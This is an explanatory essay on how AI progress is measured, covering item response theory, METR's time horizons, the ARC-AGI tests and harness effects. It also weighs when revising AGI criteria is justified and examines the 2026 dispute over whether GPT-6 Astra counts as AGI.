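One way to compare scores from two tests is to find systems that have taken both. *Item response theory* is a statistical model that places test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. It estimates ability and difficulty from the scores, whereas the logistic example assumed they were known and calculated the scores from them.

Suppose that model A scores 95% on an old test and 5% on a new one. If the old test has difficulty 0, A's ability is about 3, and the new test's difficulty must be about 6. Model B takes only the new test and scores 27%, which puts its ability at about 5. B is therefore about two units ahead of A, and we can place it on the same chart as models that took only the old test.

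Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* applies this idea to many benchmarks. It gives each model a single capability score, and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, meaning how quickly scores rise as capability does. Models don't all have to take every test, as long as they have enough tests in common. The drop from 95% to 5% in the earlier example would not appear on a chart of the index, because the index would treat it as a change in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that combining so many tests makes the resulting number harder to interpret than a measure tied to something outside the tests.

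Researchers who wait until a test is saturated before introducing its replacement get a poor link between the two, because a model's ability is hard to estimate from a score near 100%. If model A takes an old test of 500 questions and scores 50%, chance gives its estimated ability a standard error of about 0.09 units. At a score of 95% the error is 0.2 units, and at 99% it is 0.45, or nearly half a year of progress in the example. Questions with wrong official answers make the link worse, because a few of them can account for most of a strong model's errors.

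Changing tests can also make it hard to tell whether progress is speeding up. In the next table, models take the old test in the first three years and a new test from year 2 onwards. The scores fit two different histories of progress.

| Year | Old test | New test | Ability if both tests are equally steep | Ability if the new test is twice as steep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | – | 1 | 1 |
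| 2 | 88% | 12% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | – | 50% | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | – | 88% | 6 | 4 |

Progress doubled in speed after year 2 if the tests are equally steep, but its speed never changed if the new test is twice as steep. Running the year-3 model on the old test could distinguish these cases, since it should score about 98% in the first and 95% in the second. But both scores are near the ceiling, where a few faulty questions could hide the difference. Analysts usually have more than two tests, which helps, but they need tests that are informative for both weak and strong models to tell whether a step at the top of the scale is as large as one at the bottom.

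METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence was that the scores of Anthropic's models on the Capabilities Index had been rising about twice as fast as before.

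Changing the index's zero point or unit would not affect that factor of two, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not alter whether one day warmed twice as fast as another. Stretching the upper part of the scale would change it. The scale may be stretched in this way, which is a reason to be cautious about the size of the acceleration but not evidence that the pace stayed the same. METR also had other evidence, but outsiders can check little of it because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

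### Measuring tasks in human working time

METR's chart of AI progress uses a scale people already understand, human working time. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with colleagues at METR, introduced this measure in March 2025. The best models' horizon was then around 50 minutes and had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

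To estimate it, METR first times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that about four people usually try each one, and that METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate. AI systems then attempt the same tasks without help. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the last step is to fit a logistic curve for each system that relates its chance of success, p, to the human time for a task, t:

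ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t).

Here a reflects the system's ability, and b is how much harder tasks get each time their length doubles. The chance of success is 50% when log₂(t) = a ÷ b. If a is 5, b is 1 and t is in minutes, the horizon is 2⁵, or 32 minutes. The same system would succeed at 73% of 16-minute tasks and 27% of 64-minute tasks. If we required 80% success instead of 50%, its horizon would be 12 minutes.

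A 27-hour horizon means that a system completes half of the tasks that would take a person 27 hours, regardless of how long the system itself takes.

At a system's 50% horizon, it tends to solve some tasks every time and fail others every time, rather than having an even chance on each. Nguyen and Fithian found that when the same system attempted the same task repeatedly, all the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if attempts were independent and the chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human. Human time therefore leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a machine.

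Equal steps on a scale in hours may not be equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a model that did not assume each doubling of the time humans need makes a task harder by the same amount. For most task lengths, the increases were similar. But difficulty was nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task was barely harder for AI than a 3-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart.

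Correcting for this mainly changed the estimates for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, some of which moved outside METR's margins of error. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute that horizons had grown exponentially. They found that METR's published horizons were almost identical to a rescaled version of the ability estimates that Nguyen and Fithian had calculated without converting them into human time. METR's chart may therefore track ability well, even though some of its figures in minutes are misleading.

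A reanalysis of the human times, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), reached a similar conclusion. It allowed for uncertainty in those times and for people who had tried a task and failed. An error as large as the typical difference between people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because if every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same.

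An error that affects long tasks more than short ones would distort the measured growth rate of time horizons. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had timed stronger programmers on the harder tasks. If it did, those tasks would take a typical programmer longer than METR's figures suggest, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows.

### How new tasks changed the trend

METR has had to change its tasks too. In January 2026, it enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, adding some, removing 15 and revising 53, often because instructions were confusing or the scoring had errors. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times in days for the old and new sets:

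| Period | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Since 2023, horizons had grown by a factor of about 4.6 a year on the old tasks or 6.9 a year on the new ones. The two rates are based on slightly different groups of models, but the estimates for individual models also showed faster growth after the revision. The estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. GPT-5's horizon was therefore 26 times GPT-4's before the revision and 61 times afterwards, even though neither model had changed.

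METR attributed most of the change in its estimates to the new tasks and to chance, and only a little to new testing software. It thought the added tasks probably had a slightly different range of difficulty. The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error, and METR considered the revised set better overall, so the revision was not an attempt to make progress look faster. But METR also said it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks, so another reasonable choice could have given a different growth rate.

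The revised set soon became too easy as well. METR had warned in January that the set contained relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. Only 31 of the tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In a progress report covering February, METR (2026) gave the shortage of long tasks as a reason to build new ones.

Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 12 times the bottom, an increase that would take nearly 16 months at a doubling time of 131 days.

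This is a ceiling effect, even though a scale in hours has no top score. If a model solves almost every task in the set, we can tell that its horizon is long but not how long. Researchers then have to use the fitted curve to guess where success would fall to 50%, relying on a few long tasks whose human times are mostly estimates.

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which gave results on new, harder tasks. On tasks with checkable answers, it reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon grows about tenfold in a year.

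Progress has sped up, stayed the same or slowed down, depending on which earlier figure we compare with the 3.6 months. Compared with the original seven months, progress is almost twice as fast. But 3.6 months is about 110 days, which matches the 109 days METR had found for the period since 2024 on its original tasks and is slower than the 89 days it had found on the revised ones. The seven-month figure is also an average that includes the slower years before 2023, so some of the apparent acceleration had already happened when METR published it.

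All of these figures show rapid growth. Even if the horizon doubles only every seven months, it more than triples each year, and changes in the tasks cannot plausibly explain a rise from 50 minutes to 27 hours. The evidence that progress is fast is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular change in its pace.

Longer tasks may bring new distortions. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the relation between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI may not hold beyond the range already tested. If tasks of 30 to 100 hours turned out to be about equally hard for AI, a small improvement could raise a model's time horizon from 30 hours to 100. If difficulty rose steeply, the horizon would appear to stall while models kept getting better.

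### Tasks that are harder to score

METR's November update also included tasks without a clear right answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were asked to design new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But on coding and optimisation tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

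AI may progress faster on problems that a computer can check than it does in general, because developers can train models intensively on them. These problems are also the easiest to put in a benchmark. A chart made only from them could therefore overstate how fast AI is improving across all kinds of work, even if its scale were perfect. Adding open-ended tasks reduces this bias but makes scores depend on human judges, whose standards may differ or drift.

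Human time may also be a poor guide outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to apply the method to video understanding, where the time people needed for a task did little to predict whether AI would succeed. A study by Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of paid work. An average horizon in those fields would be hard to interpret, because AI could complete many long tasks while failing many short ones.

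Naam (2026) makes a related criticism of the software trend in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam compared OpenAI's and Google's figures on how their staff use AI with forecasts made by converting Capabilities Index scores into METR horizons. At 80% success, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Those ratios do not show that METR's measurements were wrong by the same factor, because converting between the scales adds its own error and work inside a company differs from a task with complete instructions and an automatic scorer. A constant gap would leave the growth rate unchanged, but Naam's more important claim is that the gap has been widening. He bases this on OpenAI's internal horizon, which grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecast horizons did. If that continues, horizons measured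 on test tasks will increasingly overstate the speed of progress in everyday research. However, four months of data from one company are too little to establish a trend, particularly because staff may give AI harder work as it improves.

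## When changing the test is justified

METR could replace its easy tasks without contradicting itself, because it had only used them to measure progress. Anyone who withdraws a criterion for intelligence, however, has to show that it was mistaken. François Chollet, Steve Newman and Dwarkesh Patel have each given a general reason why such criteria are so often mistaken.

### Skill without the ability to learn

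In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) replied to complaints about the AI effect. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that would also let them learn many other things. Playing chess well is therefore a sign of general ability in a person. A program can get the same skill in other ways, so its skill at chess doesn't imply general ability. Chollet held that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is itself to learn new skills of many kinds.

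On this view, the intelligence behind Deep Blue belonged to its engineers. They worked out how to play chess by computer and wrote down the result, and the program was "no more intelligent than the ink and paper" that record a proof. So people who denied that Deep Blue was intelligent were right to distinguish the engineers' thinking from the program it produced.

Developers can also increase a program's skill at a task by giving it more training data. Chollet imagined a program that stores every situation it meets together with a good response, and handles a new situation by reusing the response to the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, it could master any video game and still be useless at the next. He gave the real example of OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Once the public could play against it, non-champions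 found reliable ways to beat it within days. It also played with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

To allow for both shortcuts, Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Roughly, a system's score on one task is

skill × difficulty of generalising ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience),

and its intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much we value each. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at an equally difficult game, and both start with 10 units of built-in knowledge. If one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 990, their divisors are 20 and 1,000. The first is 50 times as intelligent by this measure, although neither would have an edge in a match.

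The point about engineers works well for programs that people write by hand, but less well for trained systems, which can do things their developers can't. In September 2026, OpenAI put forward a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By the company's account, which AGI Society repeats, an internal model generated the proof, so engineers hadn't worked it out and written it into the program. Chollet allowed that a learning machine may be intelligent, so anyone who uses his argument against one has to show that its success came from built-in answers or heavy practice on similar problems.

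Chollet also conceded that skill is the right thing to measure when we only want the task done. A company that needs theorems proved has no reason to care how efficiently its system learned to prove them.

### Problems that grow as people solve them

Newman, a software engineer, defended moving the goalposts in *The AI Progress Paradox*, a Second Thoughts essay from about 2023. He argued that people cannot see the full size of some problems until they have solved part of them. Engineers can't learn about the problem of windblown rubbish until a driverless car can stay in its lane, and the car won't drive enough miles to encounter fire crews until it can handle rubbish. One car had recently driven into wet concrete, and Newman knew of nobody who had foreseen that people would put traffic cones on driverless cars to confuse them.

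He thought general intelligence was a problem of this kind. Before chess programs, the only chess players were people, who could also do everything else people do. The programs showed that something could play chess without those other abilities, and in Newman's words, "only by reaching the goal can we understand that the goal was incomplete".

In 2023, Newman described Waymo and Cruise as cautious companies that had kept going after others quit, with cars still not ready for general use. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, but Waymo now carries paying passengers in several American cities and publishes comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers. The list of strange situations the cars had to handle was long but finite. Newman explained well why the work took so long, but nobody could have used his explanation in 2023 to work out how much was left, because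 repeated delays look much the same one year from the end as ten years from it.

The example also supports less than he needed. Engineers never changed the goal of carrying passengers safely without a driver, only their estimate of how much work it would take. That justifies lengthening a forecast, but not withdrawing a criterion, as people did with chess.

Newman's other example was the Advanced Placement biology exam, taken by American high-school students. He wrote that almost anyone would once have said that doing very well on it took substantial reasoning. In his view, GPT-4 had shown that shallow reasoning and an enormous store of knowledge were enough. But the result fits equally well with GPT-4 reasoning better than people expected. To choose between these explanations, we would need other evidence, such as its results on questions that take the same reasoning about unfamiliar facts.

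He had some evidence of this kind. The tasks that language models had mastered by 2023 needed no background about a particular workplace, and a qualified person could finish each part in a few minutes without revising it. He compared the models to a tennis player whose wins at all four major tournaments are little evidence of how the player would do in a cycling race. His argument resembles the warning about the first-step fallacy, but it was more specific and so could turn out wrong. The limit he described no longer holds for software, at least, since METR's longest horizons are now above a day of human work. Developers achieved this partly by training models to reason at length and use tools, so his narrower claim that simply enlarging the models of 2023 would not produce AGI could still be right.

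When a machine nearly meets a standard, people can also notice a condition they had always held but never stated. *Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, gives an example from a seminar on friendship with chatbots. If people can be friends entirely through text, it seems that a chatbot could be a friend too. A student who had such friendships replied that the friends had always assumed they would meet if one of them travelled nearby, and would be hurt if the other visited without telling them. The student had not noticed this before thinking about AI. The condition is still fair to add because we can check it against how people treat their human friends.

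### Conditions that proved too weak

Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, agreed in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that people who doubt AI often move the goalposts unfairly, but said that doing so was sometimes justified. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he wrote, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. Models had since gained general understanding, reasoning and the ability to pick up a task from a few examples, which he had thought would be enough for AGI. Yet they were nowhere near his current definition of AGI, the ability to completely automate, say, 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He concluded that his earlier definition had required too little.

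The logic is sound. If some set of abilities were enough to automate most office work, and models had those abilities, most office work would be automatable. The weak point is the evidence that most office work isn't automatable, which for Patel was mainly revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he put AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude below what AGI would bring in.

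Patel dismissed the objection that low revenue may reflect companies' slowness to adopt new technology more than the models' abilities, calling it "cope". He argued that a model that was really like a human worker would be easier to take on than a person, because it could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes. Employers also struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, but once they had found a good model, they could run as many copies as they liked. He quoted the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who pointed out that skilled and enterprising immigrants join the economy straight away.

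Rules about licences and liability could keep a capable machine out of a job, just as a good doctor who moves abroad can spend years requalifying. But most office jobs need no licence, so these rules explain only part of the gap between AI's test results and its use at work.

Zvi Mowshowitz had made a different objection in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to Patel's June 2025 essay. He expected businesses to reorganise their work around what models can do, instead of giving up when a model does not fit "existing human-shaped holes". He also noted that employers spend years training people and had put far less effort into their AI tools. This is a good reason to think existing models could be worth far more than they earn. It does not justify keeping the old conditions for AGI, because a model that needs the work redesigned around it cannot yet take over a person's job.

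Another fault of revenue as a measure is that it depends on price. If AI did work for which companies used to pay $1 trillion in wages, and competition pushed the price down to 1% of that, AI companies would earn only $10 billion from it. Employment data are a more direct measure, and they are consistent with Patel's argument. In a December 2026 essay quoted in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), Patel wrote that end-to-end automation of white-collar jobs "has not actually happened yet", as far as the data can show.

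Patel also expected to move the goalposts again. He wrote that by 2030 models would have made significant progress at learning on the job, the missing ability he emphasised most, and that he would be saying AGI needed several more things. This is candid, but it implies that he did not really believe learning on the job would be enough. His fixed criterion was automating 95% of knowledge work, and the abilities were his guesses about what that would take. As long as he keeps that criterion, other people can tell whether he was wrong.

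### What Patel gave up in 2026

Eleven months later, in November 2026, Patel changed his forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He now thought that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

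AI's progress in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. In 2023, he recalled, a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research suits these systems even better than mathematics. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better, which it can test.

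This overturned one part of the 2025 essay, in which he had found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher could discover how to build AGI while lacking a child's basic learning abilities. He had also thought that human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years. He now expects narrow systems to speed up research so much that the missing abilities arrive soon afterwards.

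Patel kept his reasons for revising the conditions. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still called GPT-6 a narrow intelligence, which could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not be his video editor. He also repeated that current models are less productive because they cannot learn as people do. So he still thinks that understanding, reasoning and learning from a few examples were not enough, but he no longer believes that a missing ability must take a long time to arrive.

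Patel's new forecast may repeat the kind of mistake he admitted to. One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the work in building AGI lies in turning vague aims into measures that a system can't game. If she is right, success at clearly stated problems is once again a poor guide to broader ability. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. He added that past advances made for one task, including the design behind today's language models, turned out to work for many others. This is reasonable evidence that better methods carry over to other tasks, but weaker evidence that AI can find those methods without people choosing what to measure.

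### How much should a pass count?

Whether changing a test is justified depends on how often systems without general ability would pass it. Suppose 1,000 AI systems take a test, and the 100 with general ability all pass. The other 900 are narrow, and 45 of them (5%) pass. The chance that a passing system is general is therefore 100 ÷ 145, or 69%.

Now suppose we learn more about the method and find that 80% of narrow systems can pass. There will be 720 narrow systems among the passes, and the chance falls to 100 ÷ 820, or 12%. In general,

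P(general | pass) = P(general) ÷ [P(general) + P(narrow) × P(pass | narrow)].

A person who moves from 69% to 12% has not cheated, even though the machine did exactly what they had asked for, as long as they have grounds for the 80%. People had such grounds with Deep Blue, because anyone could see that it only played chess, and its engineers had explained how it searched. Both facts would have been true even if Kasparov had won. Other good grounds would be that much simpler programs also pass, or that the system fails when someone changes details that shouldn't matter.

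Changing the test is not justified when someone decides it must be easy because a machine they already thought was narrow has passed it. This reasoning is circular, because they are using their opinion of the machine to dismiss evidence against that opinion.

A surprising pass gives some reason to doubt a test. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 90% chance that the test is good and only 5% of narrow systems would pass, and a 10% chance that it is bad and 80% would. The critic then expects 12.5% of narrow systems to pass. When a system passes, the chance that it is general rises from 10% to 47%, and the chance that the test is bad rises from 10% to 39%. The critic can therefore be much more suspicious of the test, but must also consider the system much more likely to be general. Returning to a 10% chance that the system is general would make sense only if narrow systems always passed.

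### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published a test based on his definition in the same 2019 paper. The test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is now called ARC-AGI-1, and its history shows how he and his colleagues responded as machines improved. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by completing a symmetrical pattern. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. The puzzles assume only very basic knowledge, such as counting and recognising objects, and each has its own rule so that practice should help little.

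*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who took the original private set scored 97% and 98%. The best AI systems of 2019 scored about 5%. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 reached about 80%. *Summits and Goalposts* describes this as surpassing the human baseline, although it was well below those two people's scores.

Chollet and Mike Knoop had by then founded ARC Prize to promote the test. After o3's result, ARC Prize (2025) said that it wanted to inspire progress by highlighting tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and that it would aim to shrink that gap towards zero with future versions. It now says the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. It defines AGI as AI that could learn everything people can, just as efficiently.

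ARC-AGI-2 followed in early 2025. It kept the grids but used harder puzzles, often combining several rules, to distinguish between stronger systems. Each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize said in a 2025 talk for AI Engineer that the team had tested more than 400 people in San Diego. ARC Prize reported that the winning entry in its 2025 competition scored 24% on the private puzzles, but by July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2.

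The grids still didn't test exploration or the ability to work out a goal, because they give the solver all the information at the start. ARC-AGI-3 replaced them with small turn-based games that come without instructions. At its launch in March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for the best AI. Just over five months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% under one of two set-ups. By November, Google and Anthropic also had models above 97%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

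*Summits and Goalposts* argues that the series does not move the goalposts, because each version is a new measurement that can come out either way, not an excuse for having been wrong. The history mostly supports this. Chollet listed the weaknesses of his first test in 2019, before any machine did well on it. He called its format too closed and suggested letting solvers ask for new examples and get feedback on their answers. The games in version 3 differ in detail, but he thought of an interactive test years before he needed one. ARC Prize also said when it launched version 3 that a top score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", so it could decline to call Astra AGI without contradicting itself.

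However, Chollet once proposed that a human-level solver of the first version could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations, including tasks that normally take human-level reasoning. Leading models now score 98.5% on that version, but if Patel is right, they still can't learn to edit his videos. The proposal therefore looks wrong, or at least premature. Chollet had called it "highly speculative", and the evidence against it comes from outside the test, so withdrawing it would be a fair revision.

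ARC Prize also wrongly predicted that even when AI solved version 3's games, it would need many more actions than people did, because it would have to explore more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The median covers only people who completed the level, which makes it a demanding standard. ARC Prize admitted its mistake and called the result a "material milestone". Testers should acknowledge an unexpected pass in this way, even if they go on to build another test.

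Patel's view does not fully account for this result. In late November he still named fast mastery of unfamiliar video games as a key difference between people and current AI. He may be right about large commercial games, since ARC's are small and follow fixed rules, but he would now need to specify which games he means.

### Two scores for one model

Astra's other score on version 3 was 62.7%. The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model retains only the notes it saves. The "Provider Adapter" harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories instead of dropping the oldest parts. The two best-known scores also come from runs with different amounts of reasoning, so comparisons within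 a row of this table are fairer.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, when its models were doing badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history grew long enough, the model also could no longer see its early moves. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

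A company that asks for different conditions after a poor result is open to the same suspicion as a critic who asks for a harder test after a good one. But OpenAI had better support than the low score, because it had examined the model's attempts, found a specific cause and shown that removing it made a large difference. The change also brought the conditions closer to those of the human testers, who could remember their plans from one move to the next.

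ARC Prize chose a common interface to compare companies fairly, and because it thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed even under those conditions. It now publishes both scores, which is better than choosing one, because the standard score shows how well a model performs with a basic interface and the other shows how well it performs with the memory its developer designed for it.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported the 99.9%. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, erred in the other direction by overstating the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with similar memory settings, though on the public games rather than the hidden ones, so the harness can't account for most of Astra's score. OpenAI's best result under the standard harness also rose, from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September.

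The human score of 100% means that people can solve every game, not that a typical person scores 100%. OpenAI estimated from the records of the human tests that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. Someone who said in September that Astra, at 62.7%, was still far below human level was comparing it with a score that most people would not reach.

### Questions to ask about a revision

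When someone withdraws a test or adds a condition, the following questions help to show whether they have a good reason:

- What did they say beforehand that a pass would show? ARC Prize had put its answer in writing before Astra played. If nobody did, later accounts of what the test was "really" for deserve less trust.
- What do they know about how the system passed, apart from the fact that it did? A study of its method, or of its failures on related tasks, can justify a lower opinion of the test.
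- Has the pass changed their opinion of the machine at all? Someone who was surprised by it, and has learned nothing else, should now think the machine more capable.
- Would the new condition also rule out people? A critic who refuses to count Astra's 99.9% because the model could remember its earlier reasoning would have to reject the human scores as well.
- Did they care about this condition before? Astra's run at 99.9% cost about $19,000, and it is reasonable to want cheaper systems. But Chollet considered including the cost of computing in his definition of intelligence and decided to leave it out. A critic who accepted that definition and now objects to the bill has changed the criterion and should say so.
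- What result would make them stop revising? For ARC Prize, the natural stopping point is when it can no longer find tasks that ordinary people manage and AI does not. It is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. Most people would fail those too, so a machine's failure would no longer reveal a gap in basic human ability.

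## The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted on X that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society pointed out the following week that neither man had given a definition of AGI, a test for it or a standard of evidence. In this case supporters of AI left the criterion unstated, whereas critics are usually accused of changing one after a machine has met it.

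### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman's claims about AGI varied in strength. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he said only "I think it might be about this model" of Astra's part in it. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left the verdict to the reader and added "I think we're there". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he predicted that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold".

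The prediction about most people's thresholds is the easiest of these claims to check, since a pollster could ask the same people the same question after each new model. The claim about an era is the hardest to check. Bauschard (2026) observes in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that the smartphone era began with phones that lacked most of what phones do now, so a failure by Astra would not show that Brockman was wrong.

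It was also unclear whether Brockman was speaking for the company. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reported that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI, while Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that the company thought the model likely marked the start of AGI. Reporters also disagreed on OpenAI's definition. Franzen used the one in the company's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Constantin wrote that OpenAI means systems generally smarter than humans. A model could meet Constantin's definition but not the charter's if it understood accounting better than any accountant but could not close a month's books without help.

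Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, wrote his post in reply to Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre campus in Abilene, Texas. Lochmiller had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Huang went on to say that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming (The Next Web, 2026).

It was also Huang's second such announcement of the year. Fortune's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026) reported the first in March. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, he pointed on that occasion to the popularity of the AI agent OpenClaw and said that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. On an earnings call in late August, he called the milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. If Huang was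 right in March, AGI cannot have arrived with Astra in September. He may have been using a stricter standard by then, but he did not say so.

### Marcus's reply

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He called Huang's post an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, a blog post from the research and consulting firm Forrester, quotes this reply and agrees that Huang's claim sounded more like marketing than measurement. But it also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had helped write a definition of AGI and then turned the debate to ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Several of those tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI.

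Marcus did not make up the tasks to keep Astra out, since he and Brundage made their bet at the end of 2024, well before Astra. The definition followed in 2025. Forrester still has a point about consistency. Someone who has endorsed two standards, and cites only the harder one when a machine does well, should also say how it does on the easier one.

### Tests with different verdicts

The AGI Society took a more useful approach, comparing Astra with tests and frameworks that researchers had already proposed. It found no generally accepted test for AGI, and the proposals differ so much that it would be hard to get a single yes or no from them. Some involve conversation, some involve a robot in a kitchen, and others involve a body of scientific work.

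The society relied on results from earlier GPT models for the oldest proposal, Turing's imitation game. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed a version in 2025, and it is reasonable to expect a stronger model from the same company to pass too, but nobody can be sure without running the test. Developers trained Astra to finish work on a computer, and a model that does this well may be worse at posing as a person, who would type slowly and be unable to answer most questions about chemistry. The society also relied on earlier GPT models' results for the Lovelace test, which requires a system to create something its designers cannot explain from the way they designed it.

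Astra's claim to be AGI is strongest on ARC-AGI-3, where it scored 99.9% in one of the two set-ups. It is weaker on the employment test proposed in 2005 by Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, which judges machines by how many of the jobs people ordinarily do they could perform. The society had no result for whole jobs, but OpenAI's figures for parts of them include 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores are remarkable for a machine, but an employee who failed this often would be doing poorly. If Astra had an independent 72.6% chance of completing each task in a five-task office routine, it would finish the routine about 20% of the time (0.726⁵). Real failures cluster on particular tasks, so it would probably do better than that on routines it can handle and never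 finish some others.

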